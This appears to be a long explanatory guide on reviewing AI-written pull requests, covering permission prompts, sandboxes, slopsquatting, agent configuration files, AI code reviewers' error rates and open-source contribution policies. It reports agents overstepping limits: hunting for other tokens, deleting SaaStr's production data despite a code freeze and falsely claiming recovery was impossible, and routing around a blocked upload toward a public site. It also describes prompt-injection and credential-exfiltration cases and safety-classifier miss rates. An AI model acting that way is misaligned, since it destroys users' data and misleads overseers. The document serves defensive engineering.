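Crane wants destructive actions to require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete. One of his suggestions is typing the volume's name, but an agent can do that as easily as a person can. Approval on a separate device would be harder for an agent to give, provided it cannot access that device or the account linked to it.

Agents had behaved this way before the PocketOS incident. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an agent that met a login error and started searching settings files for other tokens. Anthropic's incident log also includes an attempt to change the structure of a production database.

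### What Replit changed after July 2025

Nine months before the PocketOS incident, an agent on Replit, a service for building and hosting apps by prompting, deleted live data belonging to SaaStr, a community for software founders. SaaStr's account says the agent deleted 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles. Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, had been building an app on Replit for nine days. He had declared a code freeze, meaning that nothing was to change, and had repeated the instruction eleven times in capital letters. After the deletion, the agent wrongly told him that recovery was impossible, but SaaStr got its data back.

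The freeze was only a written instruction, and the agent still had write access to the database. Replit apps at the time used one database for both development and live customers. The Stack reported that Replit's chief executive called the deletion "unacceptable", and within days the company announced separate databases for development and production.

According to Replit's current documentation, the agent cannot modify the production database, though for most apps it can look up live data in a read-only copy. It can still change the structure of the development database, and those changes reach production when the developer publishes the app. Replit flags changes that could remove data, lets the developer test them on a copy and applies them only after the developer approves. A careless approval can still lose data. For example, if Replit asks whether a column was renamed and the developer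 doesn't confirm that it was, the contents of the old column are lost.

### How carefully people read permission prompts

Many coding agents ask before they run a command, which should in principle catch a deletion like the one at PocketOS. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts, compared with the company's earlier figure of 93%. Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading the prompts. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude proposes, so they do push back on questions they care about, though their reasons may be unrelated to safety.

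A better test is to show people a prompt they should refuse. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers use Claude Code in a test environment, and partway through each session one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% for testers who had already seen 50 or more prompts. Testers had nothing of their own to lose, so developers working on their own systems may refuse more often.

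The same post reports that auto mode, in which a classifier approves or blocks each action instead of the user, stopped 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). People blocked only six of the commands that the classifier let through, so requiring both approvals would have raised the share stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. However, Anthropic sells the product and chose the commands, and the classifier did somewhat worse on real cases. In the earlier evaluation, it missed 17% of 52 actions in which an agent had gone beyond what an employee wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had consented to.

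Permission prompts also vary in how much information they give the user. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files, and linked 31 of them to prompts that did not explain what a command would do. A request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever that script contains. In 80 reports, including some of those 31, the user had approved everything in advance. These are only reported cases, so they don't show how often either problem occurs.

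One might infer from Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, that people refuse more often when a prompt describes the consequence in ordinary language. In the experiment, 113 participants from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through 18 everyday actions, seven of which went beyond the task. Participants who reviewed each action individually blocked 59.6% of those seven. That is far above 13.6%, but the tasks behind the two figures differed in many ways besides the wording of the prompts, including how many there were.

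Yan's main result is a reason for caution about asking users for approval less often. Some participants first set a rule for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never". They saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, but blocked only about 40% of excessive actions. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. Perhaps having set rules made them feel protected. Some of these participants joined after random assignment had ended, so the comparison is not fully randomized. The safer lesson for a team is to set irreversible actions to "never" wherever it can.

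### What an isolated workspace does

An isolated workspace, or sandbox, replaces most questions with a fixed boundary. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports that it cut the number of prompts by 84% in the company's own use, so a developer who used to see 100 would see 16. The operating system enforces two limits on every command the agent runs, including any program that the command starts:

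1. The agent can change files only in its working folder, and the team can block it from reading others.
2. Its network traffic goes through a separate program outside the workspace, which allows connections only to approved servers.

Limits on file access and network access depend on each other. An agent with no network limit could read a secret key and send it anywhere, and an agent with no file limit could remove the network limit by altering files elsewhere on the machine.

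Claude Code's web version also keeps the real GitHub credential outside the workspace, so an agent that searched the workspace would find only a substitute. When the agent pushes its work, it sends the substitute to a program outside the workspace, which checks that the push goes to the right branch, attaches the real credential and forwards the request.

Isolation would have stopped the PocketOS deletion if it had hidden the file containing the token or blocked connections to Railway. It might have done neither, because the file may have been in the working folder, and work on a staging environment hosted by Railway may require a connection to Railway.

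Approved connections are a common weak point, because a team that approves a server also approves everything that anyone can do there. In a case that outside researchers disclosed to Anthropic, hidden instructions in a file led Claude Cowork to upload a user's other files to an outsider's account on Anthropic's own service. The boundary allowed the upload, as designed, because Cowork cannot run without connecting to that service. Anthropic now checks whose account a request uses as well as where it is going.

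### Why people grant too much

Tight limits create extra work, sometimes for people other than those who set them. Anthropic describes isolation as safe but high-maintenance, because somebody has to configure each new tool or server the agent needs. If the password-reset agent can't reach the program that catches test emails, it stops, and the developer has to leave other work to find out why.

Stricter checking by software also causes interruptions. The first stage of Anthropic's classifier, on its own, wrongly blocked 8.5% of 10,000 ordinary actions. Adding a second stage reduced this to 0.4%, but raised the share of excessive actions that got through from 6.6% to 17%. At those rates, a session with 200 ordinary actions would have 17 needless blocks with the first stage alone and about one with both, which is an understandable reason for a company to use both.

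People who tire of interruptions often remove the limit altogether. By Anthropic's count, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks off. Nearly half of its command-line users have written a rule that lets some commands run without a prompt. Most of those rules allow an interpreter such as Python, which can run any program, so in practice they permit almost anything.

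In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants said they used "Always Allow" just to make prompts go away. The paper's solution was to limit what that button permitted, so that one click might allow changes in only a single folder. Participants then chose "Always Allow" 3.5 times as often as in the ordinary system, and 41.9% of the agent's actions went ahead under an earlier approval. The study is small, but the idea is sensible because the convenient choice permits less. By contrast, the easiest path on Railway's token page produced the broadest token, by Abdelwahab's own description.

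*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) reports that practitioners described agents doing more than they had asked while staying within the permitted folder. It also reports that agents look for another route when a user denies a request. The other route may be worse. At Anthropic, after an upload to an internal drive failed, Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site, and the classifier blocked the attempt. A team that blocks one route should therefore consider what else the agent could reach, starting with any stored credentials.

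### Packages that the agent adds

Code can also gain access through packages, which are ready-made components from public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. A package can run code when it is installed or when the program loads it. If the password reset adds a package, that code may run first on the developer's machine, then in the build job and in production, each time with the permissions available there.

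Language models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. In an attack called slopsquatting, an attacker guesses such a name, registers it and waits for someone to install the package. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) tested five models on about 40,000 programming questions each and checked the packages they named against the live registries. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the mentions were of invented packages. All five models invented 104 of the same names, so a single malicious package could reach users of several companies' models.

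Only 25 of the 2,282 package names that the models invented (about 1%) had been registered six months later, and Churilov confirmed malware in just one of those. If people are as likely to register a rarely invented name as a common one, about one package mention in 1,800 to 2,500 would point to an invented name that had since been registered. But the models also suggested at least 23 names that had carried malware before the registries removed it.

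These models answered from memory. An agent that tries to install a missing package gets an error and can correct itself, so fewer invented names should end up in a finished pull request. But if an attacker has already registered the name, the installation succeeds and the agent gets no error.

For the same reason, finding that a package exists does not show that it is safe. The reviewer can list the names that the change adds to the dependency files and check them against the installation instructions in the documentation of the software the agent meant to use. A recent creation date or a missing link to a known project deserves an explanation. In Python, the name in the code may legitimately differ from the name in the registry. For example, a program that contains `import yaml` normally needs the package PyYAML. In an earlier version, Churilov wrongly listed 26 names as invented because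 of this kind of mismatch.

Kemper (2025), in *When the Vibes Are Off*, argues that checking every package contradicts the purpose of vibe coding, which is to work without such effort. That is true for someone building a weekend project, but a reviewer deciding on a merge needs to check only the added packages and their dependencies. A password reset may need no new package to check, since the service can already send email.

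### Files that configure agents

A pull request can also change what future agents do by editing the files that configure or instruct them. Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Much?*, distinguish configuration files, which can list the actions an agent may take without asking, from rules and guidance files, which give it instructions in ordinary language. In February 2026 they found such files in 12.08% of 128,018 GitHub projects. Many tools load them automatically, so a developer who downloads the repository may get the settings along with the code.

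Claude Code used to read a project's settings, which could include a command to run at startup, before it asked the user whether to trust the folder. A developer who opened somebody's pull request in Claude Code to review it could therefore run that person's command before agreeing to anything. Anthropic has since changed the program to read the settings only after the user agrees. The protection still depends on the user's answer to a prompt, and the evidence on how well prompts work is not encouraging. It is safer to read changes to settings files in the browser first and to open unfamiliar branches only in an isolated workspace.

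An outsider can also plant instructions in the documentation, comments and error messages that an agent reads as it works, to make it act against its user. This attack is called prompt injection, and models have become much better at resisting it. In a test that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. However, the attempts were 72 scenarios repeated ten times, and the testers had optimised the scenarios against an older model, so a determined attacker might do better.

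The defence is also weak when the harmful request comes from the user. In an exercise at Anthropic, a researcher tricked an employee into pasting in a prompt that told Claude to send out stored passwords. Claude complied in 24 of 25 runs. Anthropic concludes that only limits on file access and network connections would have stopped this, because nothing distinguished the instruction from the user's own wishes.

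A change to an agent's settings or guidance should therefore have an owner and a stated reason, as a change to access-control code should. If the password-reset pull request added a rule allowing every Python command, the reviewer should ask for that rule to be removed, even if the rest of the change were perfect.

### The build job's extra permission

The invented pull request contains no such rule, but it changes a line in the CI settings from `contents: read` to `contents: write`, which lets the build job change the repository as well as read it. The description doesn't mention this. Suppose the session log shows that the agent added the permission so the job could update a test-coverage badge in the README, then gave up on the badge without removing the permission.

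The edit is one line in 900, but it affects every later change, not just the password reset. The job installs packages and runs proposed code before anyone has approved either. With write access, a malicious package could use the job's token to add commits or alter a release. Rules that protect the main branch may block some of this but may not cover other branches. Depending on how the company has set up CI, the service may read its settings from the proposed version, so the new permission could take effect while the pull request is still waiting for review.

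The reviewer can check whether the job needs write permission by restoring `contents: read` and rerunning CI. All 40 tests pass, so they don't need it. If a later step needed to write, for instance to publish a release, the company could put that step in a separate job that runs only on merged code.

The reviewer can check the finished program in a similar way: give it a database login that can use only the accounts and reset-link tables, then request a reset. Any error will show which access is missing, and the team can decide whether to grant it. The restricted login would not stop someone from using a link from last spring to take over an account, because the program needs permission to replace customers' passwords.

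## Using AI reviewers

A team with more pull requests than its reviewers can read may have another AI review them. An AI reviewer is a language model that reads a proposed change and comments on it or recommends accepting or rejecting it. Each review costs cents and usually finishes within a minute or so, so a team can run one on every pull request. The value of the AI's approval depends on how often it accepts faulty changes and rejects sound ones.

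### How an AI reviewer reaches a verdict

Some AI reviewers receive only the diff, where omissions are hard for a model to spot, much as they are for a person. Guo and colleagues gave a small model only the diffs of nine patches that each left out required behaviour, and it accepted all nine. Other reviewers also get the original request, the rest of the repository and a workspace for running code.

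Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, used this fuller setup:

1. Software starts an isolated workspace containing the repository with the change applied. The workspace can connect only to the model.
2. The model receives the text of the request and general instructions. It should reject a change only for an unmet requirement or a functional defect that matters, and mention anything else as feedback.
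3. The model reads files, runs commands and can write its own tests.
4. It returns "pass" or "fail" in a fixed format, with its findings. An unreadable verdict does not count as a pass.

The reviewer does not receive the messages of the agent that wrote the change, so that agent's explanations can't influence the review. An effort setting controls how much work the model does before it answers.

With this setup, a reviewer of the password reset would have the 15-minute requirement in the developer's own words. It could test the requirement by starting the service, moving the clock forward and opening an old link, but it wouldn't be required to. At low effort, Claude Opus 5.5 ran no tests in 23 of its 90 reviews, and it accepted 18 patches without any recorded reasoning.

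### Ninety patches and three models

Shen and colleagues studied how much effort a reviewer needs to catch plausible but wrong patches. They chose 90 patches that agents had written for Django, all of which passed the SWE-bench Verified tests. They labelled the patches using the stronger SWE-ABS tests and, after some corrections, counted 55 as wrong and 35 as correct. Three Claude 5.5 models reviewed every patch once at each of three effort levels, for 810 reviews in total.

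| Model and effort | Wrong patches accepted (of 55) | Correct patches rejected (of 35) | Average cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus, low | 37 (67%) | 2 (6%) | $0.044 |
| Opus, medium | 26 (47%) | 2 (6%) | $0.095 |
| Opus, high | 25 (45%) | 2 (6%) | $0.120 |
| Sonnet, low | 36 (65%) | 2 (6%) | $0.023 |
| Sonnet, medium | 33 (60%) | 3 (9%) | $0.027 |
| Sonnet, high | 27 (49%) | 3 (9%) | $0.047 |
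| Haiku, low | 43 (78%) | 2 (6%) | $0.002 |
| Haiku, medium | 35 (64%) | 7 (20%) | $0.004 |
| Haiku, high | 28 (51%) | 4 (11%) | $0.008 |

Every setting accepted at least 45% of the wrong patches. False alarms were much rarer, and most settings rejected only two or three correct patches.

More effort helped all three models, though at different levels. Opus caught 11 more wrong patches at medium effort than at low, but only one more at high than at medium. Sonnet improved mainly between medium and high, while Haiku improved at both steps. Haiku at high effort caught 27 wrong patches. Opus at medium effort caught 29, but cost about twelve times as much. There were too few patches to tell whether the two are equally good. Hypotheses were registered before the reviews began only for Opus, so the results for Sonnet and Haiku are exploratory.

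The labels are less certain than they look in the table. Shen and colleagues rechecked all 90 against written rules and changed eleven. Eight patches went from wrong to correct, seven because the failing test checked a detail that the issue didn't specify and one because the test was broken. Three went from correct to wrong because they mishandled an input that the official fix handles. The changes lowered the share of wrong patches that Opus at high effort accepted, which was 55% with the original labels. The researchers already knew the reviewers' verdicts when they rechecked the labels, which risked bias, but they settled the rules before rescoring, and the main conclusions are the same with either set of labels.

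A larger doubt is that some tests may demand more than the issue asked for. Three of the 55 wrong patches had no failing test. For the other 52, Claude Opus 5.5, itself one of the models under test, judged whether the issue required the tested behaviour. It judged that the issue did in six cases and did not in 32, and that 14 were unclear. With those 32 excluded, Opus at high effort accepted 8 of the remaining 23 wrong patches (35%), and the experiment no longer clearly shows that high effort beats low effort for any model. Of the six patches that broke a clear requirement, Opus accepted one at both medium and high effort.

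A good AI reviewer probably misses a requirement that is plainly stated, like the one in the password-reset request, less than 45% of the time. But six patches are too few to give a reliable lower figure, and real requests also leave many requirements unstated.

Opus's memory of Django's official fixes may also have affected the results. From the issue text alone, it could reproduce 67% of the lines in those fixes that did not appear in the issue. It accepted 71% of wrong patches when its review drew on memory of the fix, compared with 46% otherwise. It may have approved patches that resembled the fix it remembered, or the patches in those reviews may have been harder to judge. Its error rates could be different on a company's private code, which it would not have memorised.

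Shen develops Trust My Bot, a tool that runs an AI reviewer before every push, and Zhang is a project member. They had an interest in finding that such reviewers work well, but concluded that no setting was a strong gate.

### What a pass is worth

The error rates alone don't tell a team how many accepted patches are faulty, because that also depends on how many faulty patches arrive. By Shen and colleagues' count, the stronger tests reject 16.7% of agents' passing Django patches. If 1,000 such patches arrive and Opus reviews them at high effort, the approximate result is:

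| | Wrong | Correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer accepts | 75 | 785 | 860 |
| Reviewer rejects | 92 | 48 | 140 |
| Total | 167 | 833 | 1,000 |

The share of correct patches rises from 83% before review to 91% among those the reviewer accepts. This improvement costs about $120, or $1.30 for each wrong patch caught. But about one in eleven accepted patches is still wrong, and about a third of the rejected ones are correct.

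A higher false-alarm rate quickly makes rejections less useful, because there are many more correct patches than wrong ones. Haiku at its medium setting would catch 61 wrong patches and reject 167 correct ones. Better coding agents would also make rejections less useful, by producing fewer wrong patches. If only 50 of the 1,000 patches were wrong, Opus at high effort would catch about 27 and reject 54 correct ones.

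Of the 232 reviews that rejected a patch, 216 included a way to reproduce the problem, either an input and its result or a command the model had run. A developer can often check such a claim in a minute. False alarms can also be useful, since in 18 of the 27 the reviewer had described a real defect that the official fix shares. These figures are approximate because language models made the classifications and nobody checked them.

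Reviews that accept a patch can still contain warnings. Across all settings, reviewers accepted wrong patches 290 times, and in 111 of those cases the written feedback named the defect that made the patch wrong. The reviewer may have decided that the issue did not require the behaviour in question. A team that reads only the verdicts would miss these warnings.

### Why a second AI reviewer adds less than expected

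If one reviewer accepts about half of all wrong patches, a second might seem likely to halve the number that remain. That would be true if their mistakes were independent. Opus at medium effort accepted 26 of the 55 wrong patches and Haiku at high effort accepted 28, so with independent mistakes we would expect both to accept:

55 × (26/55) × (28/55) ≈ 13 patches

Opus and Haiku both accepted 21 of the wrong patches. Adding Haiku to Opus would therefore catch five more wrong patches instead of 13, and might add up to four more false alarms. Some patches are hard for both models. Shen and colleagues found that the patch under review explained far more of the variation in catches than the choice of model and effort did.

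Asking the same model again may add even less. When Opus repeated 20 reviews at high effort, its verdict never changed, but with so few repeats the true rate of change could be as high as 16%. Guo and colleagues compared changing the reviewer, adding votes and supplying different evidence, and found that only different evidence consistently improved results.

If an AI author and an AI reviewer tend to read an ambiguous request the same way, the reviewer will approve the author's misreading. Guo and colleagues cite earlier work that found AI oversight weakens when the judge and the agent make related errors.

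*AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a LeadDev survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the US and Europe, in which 47% said their organisations rely on AI coding agents to review the code those agents wrote. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey. In the same survey, 82% said that developers manually review most or all AI-generated code before it is merged, so agent review does not necessarily replace human review. Paul Nashawaty, an analyst quoted in the article, sees a place for AI review but would not use the agent that wrote the code as its final validator.

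A model reviewing its own work may repeat its mistakes, even in a new session without its earlier reasoning. A model from another company may make different mistakes, though the evidence for this is thin. *Cross-Provider Review as a Runtime Contract for Coding Agents* (2026) piloted such reviews, which found significant problems. But the pilot covered only 20 pairs on one codebase and could not show that the reviews caused any benefit.

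### AI review in working teams

Most developers who use AI reviewers think they help. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at Microsoft and analysed 2,590 survey responses from July and August 2026. Among respondents who had used AI for review, 78% said the quality of their reviews had improved and 68% said their reviews were faster.

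Newman and colleagues found that none of four measures of AI review use and exposure was associated with less difficulty handling the volume of pull requests. People who used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty. The most overloaded developers may be the most likely to adopt these tools, and several interviewees said they had adopted them because of their workload, so the result doesn't show that the tools fail to save time. It does suggest that an AI reviewer alone won't clear a team's backlog.

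One reason may be that AI comments create extra work. Of the respondents who answered a question about AI comments on pull requests, 89% said they checked whether the comments were valid. More than half (54%) said AI comments missed some important issues at least half the time. One interviewee described comments that made no sense but sounded reasonable enough that people changed correct code and introduced problems.

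In *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review*, Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) followed 1.02 million pull requests in 207 public projects from before AI review to the use of AI agents. In projects that adopted agents quickly after little earlier use of AI review, the time to a decision fell from 10.4 days per thousand changed lines to 5.9. In projects that adopted AI gradually, it fell from 8.5 days to 6.0. Projects that had relied heavily on earlier AI reviewers saw no significant change.

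A faster decision may just mean that people read less. When agents began the review or several agents took part, the agents usually posted a summary and a person replied with one short comment. In one case the person wrote, "I cannot reproduce the bug, but the change looks very reasonable to me", and the project merged the change.

Zhong and colleagues also found more warning signs in reviews that involved AI, but this is weak evidence of worse quality. The increase came mainly from one sign, which is that the same reviewer handled at least half of an author's pull requests. Any bot that comments on every pull request will trigger it, however good its comments are. The study did not measure how many defects got past review.

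Developers adopt few of the changes that AI reviewers suggest. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) analysed 278,790 review conversations in 300 projects and found that developers adopted 16.6% of AI agents' code suggestions, a significantly lower share than for human suggestions. Adopted AI suggestions were also associated with larger increases in code size and complexity than adopted human ones. Developers still had to read the suggestions they rejected, some of which may have been right.

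*From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Banik et al., 2026) compared pull requests that only bots had commented on with those that only people had. Projects merged 45.2% of the 281 bot-only pull requests and 68.4% of the 1,176 human-only ones. The paper attributes the bot-only group's lower merge rate partly to noisy comments. A keyword search found that in 60% of the bot-only pull requests closed without merging, no more than 30% of the comments concerned a serious problem.

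The data do not fully support that explanation. Chowdhury and colleagues did not calculate the same share for merged pull requests, whose comments may have been equally noisy. Maintainers may also have left some pull requests to the bots because they did not want to merge them. The comparison is still a reason not to treat a bot's review as a substitute for a maintainer's.

The most favourable company record comes from He and colleagues. The share of changes that were reverted did not rise as AI review spread, even though the company began approving some changes automatically late in the study. But faults that nobody has noticed don't show up in reverts.

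### Better evidence or a better model?

AI reviewers will probably improve as models do. At medium effort, Opus accepted fewer wrong patches than Sonnet or Haiku, and models stronger than Opus 5.5 are already available. But stronger models also write the code, and the faults that remain may be ones that similar models tend to miss. So a team can't assume that the share of faulty changes it accepts will fall as fast as its reviewer improves.

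In Guo and colleagues' experiments, larger models were not necessarily more reliable reviewers. Given a structured summary of each patch without test results, a model with 235 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) caught 28% of faulty patches and wrongly rejected 19% of good ones. A model with 8 billion parameters caught 70% of faulty patches but wrongly rejected 75% of good ones. The smaller model rejected most patches, whether good or faulty, and neither model could reliably tell them apart.

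Guo and colleagues also put their generated tests in a longer sequence of checks. Software first rejected empty patches and those that caused new errors in automatic code analysis, then ran the generated tests. The small model reviewed the remaining patches and could answer "uncertain".

On the same 121 patches as before, this sequence caught 76% of the faulty ones but rejected 21 of the 32 good ones. The automatic checks settled only 36 patches, and the small model made 19 of the 21 wrongful rejections. The Claude reviewers in the other experiment instead accepted too many faulty patches. The two experiments used different models, patches and instructions, so a team can't adopt either one's error rate as its own.

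A team can test its AI reviewer on old changes, such as 20 that later needed a fix and 20 that did not. It should hide anything that reveals the outcome from the reviewer, then count both the faulty changes it accepts and the sound ones it rejects. A test this small can show that a reviewer is very poor, but it isn't enough to establish that one is good. If the reviewer accepted 9 of the 20 faulty changes, the 95% confidence interval for its true acceptance rate on such changes would run from about 26% to 66%.

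When a test gives a clear result, software should act on it directly. In another part of the experiments, Guo and colleagues checked cases where a reviewer had rejected a correct patch despite having the official test results. Each time, the model had reported that the tests failed when the results showed they had passed.

### A filter before human review

The best time to use an AI reviewer is before the author asks a person to look. The author can then deal with the false alarms, and the human reviewer gets a change with fewer obvious faults. In the Microsoft survey, 27% of respondents chose an expected self-review step, manual or with AI, as one of the two most helpful ways to reduce the burden of review, more than chose any other option. This shows what developers prefer, but Newman and colleagues did not measure whether self-review led to fewer defects.

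The reviewer should work in a new session. It should have the original request and a place to run the code, but not the first agent's closing message. For Opus 5.5, medium effort is a reasonable default, while the smaller models did better at high effort. The author should check each reported fault by repeating the steps the reviewer gives, and should read the feedback even when the reviewer passes the code.

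An AI reviewer's approval should not be the only approval for code that controls accounts or money. It also should not shorten the human review of that code, because the remaining faults are the ones the AI missed. With the figures above, merging every accepted patch would let through 75 faulty ones in every 1,000, and a second model would catch fewer of those than its accuracy suggests. An agent's review of its own work should never count as independent approval.

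For the password reset, a good AI reviewer might run the sixteen-minute check itself and report that the old link still works. It might instead return "pass" with a note that no code reads `expires_at`, and the developer would then learn of the fault only by reading the note.

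## Deciding what gets human review and when to merge

A reviewer who ran every check described so far on every pull request would finish very few of them. A team therefore has to decide which pull requests a person should review, and how much evidence each of the others needs before it can merge.

### Limiting what enters the queue

This problem is worst for open-source projects because anyone can send them a change. Of the 118 project policies examined in *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop*, 78% allow AI-assisted contributions and 22% discourage them. Many of the newer rules try to protect reviewers' time.

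The simplest measure is to limit how many pull requests a person without write access can have open at once, which GitHub lets projects do (GitHub, 2026). Someone who reaches the limit can't open another until one of theirs is closed or merged. Drafts don't count, and maintainers can exempt people they trust. Pull requests opened by an agent count towards its user's limit, according to GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise*.

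Vouching filters people instead. Mitchell Hashimoto, who created the terminal program Ghostty, wrote a tool for this called Vouch. According to Willison (2026), it keeps out anyone whom existing contributors have not vouched for, and each project decides how people earn a vouch. A vouch is evidence about a person's record, so it would not stop a faulty change from a trusted colleague, such as the password reset.

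Some projects want contributors to discuss a change before submitting code. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* cites Docusaurus, a tool for building documentation sites, which began requiring prior approval after receiving unsolicited thousand-line pull requests. The most common countermeasure in that survey, at 48.4%, was to close poor pull requests aggressively. Apache Flink's policy lists some grounds for closing a pull request, including tests that don't exercise the change.

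Projects set different rules for AI-assisted contributions. Ghostty's *AI Usage Policy* requires contributors to disclose which tool they used and how much it did, and to be able to explain the change without AI help. Ghostty also asks that each pull request relate to an issue the project has already accepted, according to *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026). Its maintainers are exempt from the AI rules because they have already shown good judgement, according to *You can contribute if you* (2026). The same study lists LLVM among six projects that reserve their easiest issues for newcomers. Apache DataFusion, a query engine, accepts AI-assisted work only if a person has supervised it.

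Ladybird, a web browser still in development, went furthest: in June 2026 it closed every open public pull request and stopped accepting new ones. Kling (2026) explained in *Changing How We Develop Ladybird* that a substantial patch no longer shows substantial effort, and so is no longer a reasonable sign of good faith. He also gave reasons that would apply without AI: a browser runs untrusted material from the whole internet, the first test release was approaching, and attackers have spent years earning maintainers' trust in other projects.

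| Project | Who can open a pull request | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| LLVM | Anyone | Label substantial AI-generated content |
| Ghostty | Anyone with an accepted issue | Disclose all AI use and understand all the code |
| DataFusion | Anyone, with at most three open | Supervise the agent |
| Ladybird | Maintainers | Answer for the change once it is in the browser |

### DataFusion's backlog

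DataFusion is the best documented of these cases because one of its maintainers has published figures. Lamb (2026), in *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026*, reports about 300 open pull requests in the summer and 500 by mid-October. The number of accounts opening their first pull request each month more than tripled between June and October. One account opened twelve in under three hours.

The project introduced the cap of three and began declining work from unsupervised agents. Maintainers used a script to find unusually prolific authors, and closed their pull requests more readily if these authors ignored review comments or pasted in an agent's replies. DataFusion also moved most of its automatic tests for outside contributions to the contributors' own copies of the repository, where the tests use the contributors' GitHub allowance.

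Moving the tests had the clearest result. On some days in the fall, CI jobs had waited more than seven hours to start, but after the move CI took minutes. The project still runs the full tests on the merged code before accepting it, so the last check is as strong as before.

On 1 December, Lamb wrote that the number of open pull requests was still climbing and that he didn't expect this to change. A cap per person can't stop growth that comes from new people, since 167 accounts with three pull requests each are enough to reach 500. The cap may have slowed the growth, but there is no comparison to show by how much.

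Lamb also began requesting changes far more often, even on pull requests that somebody had already approved, because some maintainers seemed to be relying entirely on an agent's review. In one case he asked an author to read the generated comments and rewrite them in their own words, and the change shrank from 1,526 added lines to 1,164. Another pull request shrank from more than 1,200 changed lines to 191. In a third case, several authors had each patched the handling of one kind of query, and each patch had caused wrong results elsewhere, a problem nobody could have found by reading one diff at a time. The maintainers stopped taking the patches and started on a general design. Lamb chose these examples, so they don't show how often such requests help.

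### What projects lose by closing the door

Restrictions affect people with no track record most. In *My plan for reviewing PRs in Open Source Projects*, Lamb (2026) gives priority to people who use the software, then to earlier contributors, to changes that other contributors have approved, and to GitHub accounts more than a year old. He admits that this creates a chicken-and-egg problem for newcomers, but trusts that motivated ones will find a way.

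According to *You can contribute if you*, the Zig programming language project treats a contributor's first review as an investment in someone who may later help run the project. Zig bans AI contributions altogether, partly because a reviewer who corrects an agent's work may not be teaching anyone.

Newcomers were already having less success getting pull requests merged. *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (2026) followed 294 repositories and compared the year after AI adoption with a forecast based on earlier trends. People who contributed only once opened 5.84% more pull requests than forecast, and the share merged was 18.18% below the forecast. Poorer submissions and stricter maintainers would both lower that share, and the figures don't show how much each contributed. In total, the repositories received about 520 more pull requests a week than forecast, or fewer than two each, so the surge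 in pull requests at DataFusion is not typical.

Rahman and colleagues cite an older study in which casual contributors made up 49% of the contributors to popular GitHub projects but wrote only 1.7% of the commits. A project that closes to casual contributors therefore loses little code now. The larger risk is that it runs short of maintainers in five years, because some of them would have started as casual contributors. In April, two months before Ladybird closed to casual contributors, Ladybird (2026) reported that 7 of its 35 contributors that month were making their first commit. Work has continued since the closure, and the August update from Ladybird (2026) describes a new style engine and video playback on Twitch, but it is too early to see any shortage of maintainers.

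Restrictions can also penalise the wrong people. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* found that maintainers closed some pull requests with no reason given except that they looked AI-generated. Given how poorly software detects AI authorship, some of those judgements are probably wrong, and the contributor has nothing specific to correct. A cap or an accepted-issue rule is fairer in this respect because contributors can check whether they have met it.

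### What makes a reviewer willing to spend time

Rahman and colleagues asked reviewers what an AI-authored pull request needs before they will start reviewing it. Of those reviewers, 66.5% wanted passing tests, 56.9% wanted a clear description of its purpose, and 41.8% wanted evidence that a known person would maintain the code. Only 19.2% said they applied the same criteria whoever the author was.

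The most common reason for postponing or skipping a review was a vague or generic AI-written description (64.9%). About half would put off a very large change that the author had not split up, and the same share would put off any change that altered behaviour without adding tests. Rahman and colleagues call the work that such submissions leave to the reviewer "reviewability debt".

Respondents were more welcoming to newcomers than many written policies are. If they suspected that a stranger's pull request was AI-generated, 55.6% would ask the person to show that they understood it, and only 12.6% would close it for looking like unedited AI output. Respondents were most often persuaded by a professional response to early feedback (82.4%) and testing evidence beyond "it works for me" (81.2%), while an active GitHub profile persuaded 23.4%. Lamb uses account age, but he does so to sort hundreds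 of pull requests before reading them, when contributors have not yet had a chance to respond to feedback.

People may describe themselves as more patient than they are, and the survey offered most of these answers as ready-made options. The results also come from the same 239 practitioners as *Plausible Is Not Enough*, so agreement between the two papers is not independent confirmation.

When an AI-authored change had passed CI, 73.6% of survey respondents would probably accept it without further explanation if it was a low-risk cleanup, compared with 5.4% if it was security-sensitive code. That 68-point gap is about twice the largest gap between human-authored and AI-authored changes of the same type. Reviewers seem to care more about what a change could damage than about who wrote it, which is a good reason to base merge rules on risk and apply them to human and AI authors alike.

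### Three risk tiers

A risk tier is a class of changes that must all meet the same requirements. The team assigns a change to a tier by asking how much harm a fault could do, whether the team could undo that harm, and how many people or other parts of the system the fault would affect. The worst answer determines the tier. For example, deleting an old database column may take only one line of code, but it belongs in the top tier because reverting that line doesn't bring the data back.

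| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible harm | Minor inconvenience | A feature fails or gives wrong results | Loss of money, data, privacy or control of an account |
| Reversibility | A revert restores everything | A revert and some repair work | Some of the harm is permanent |
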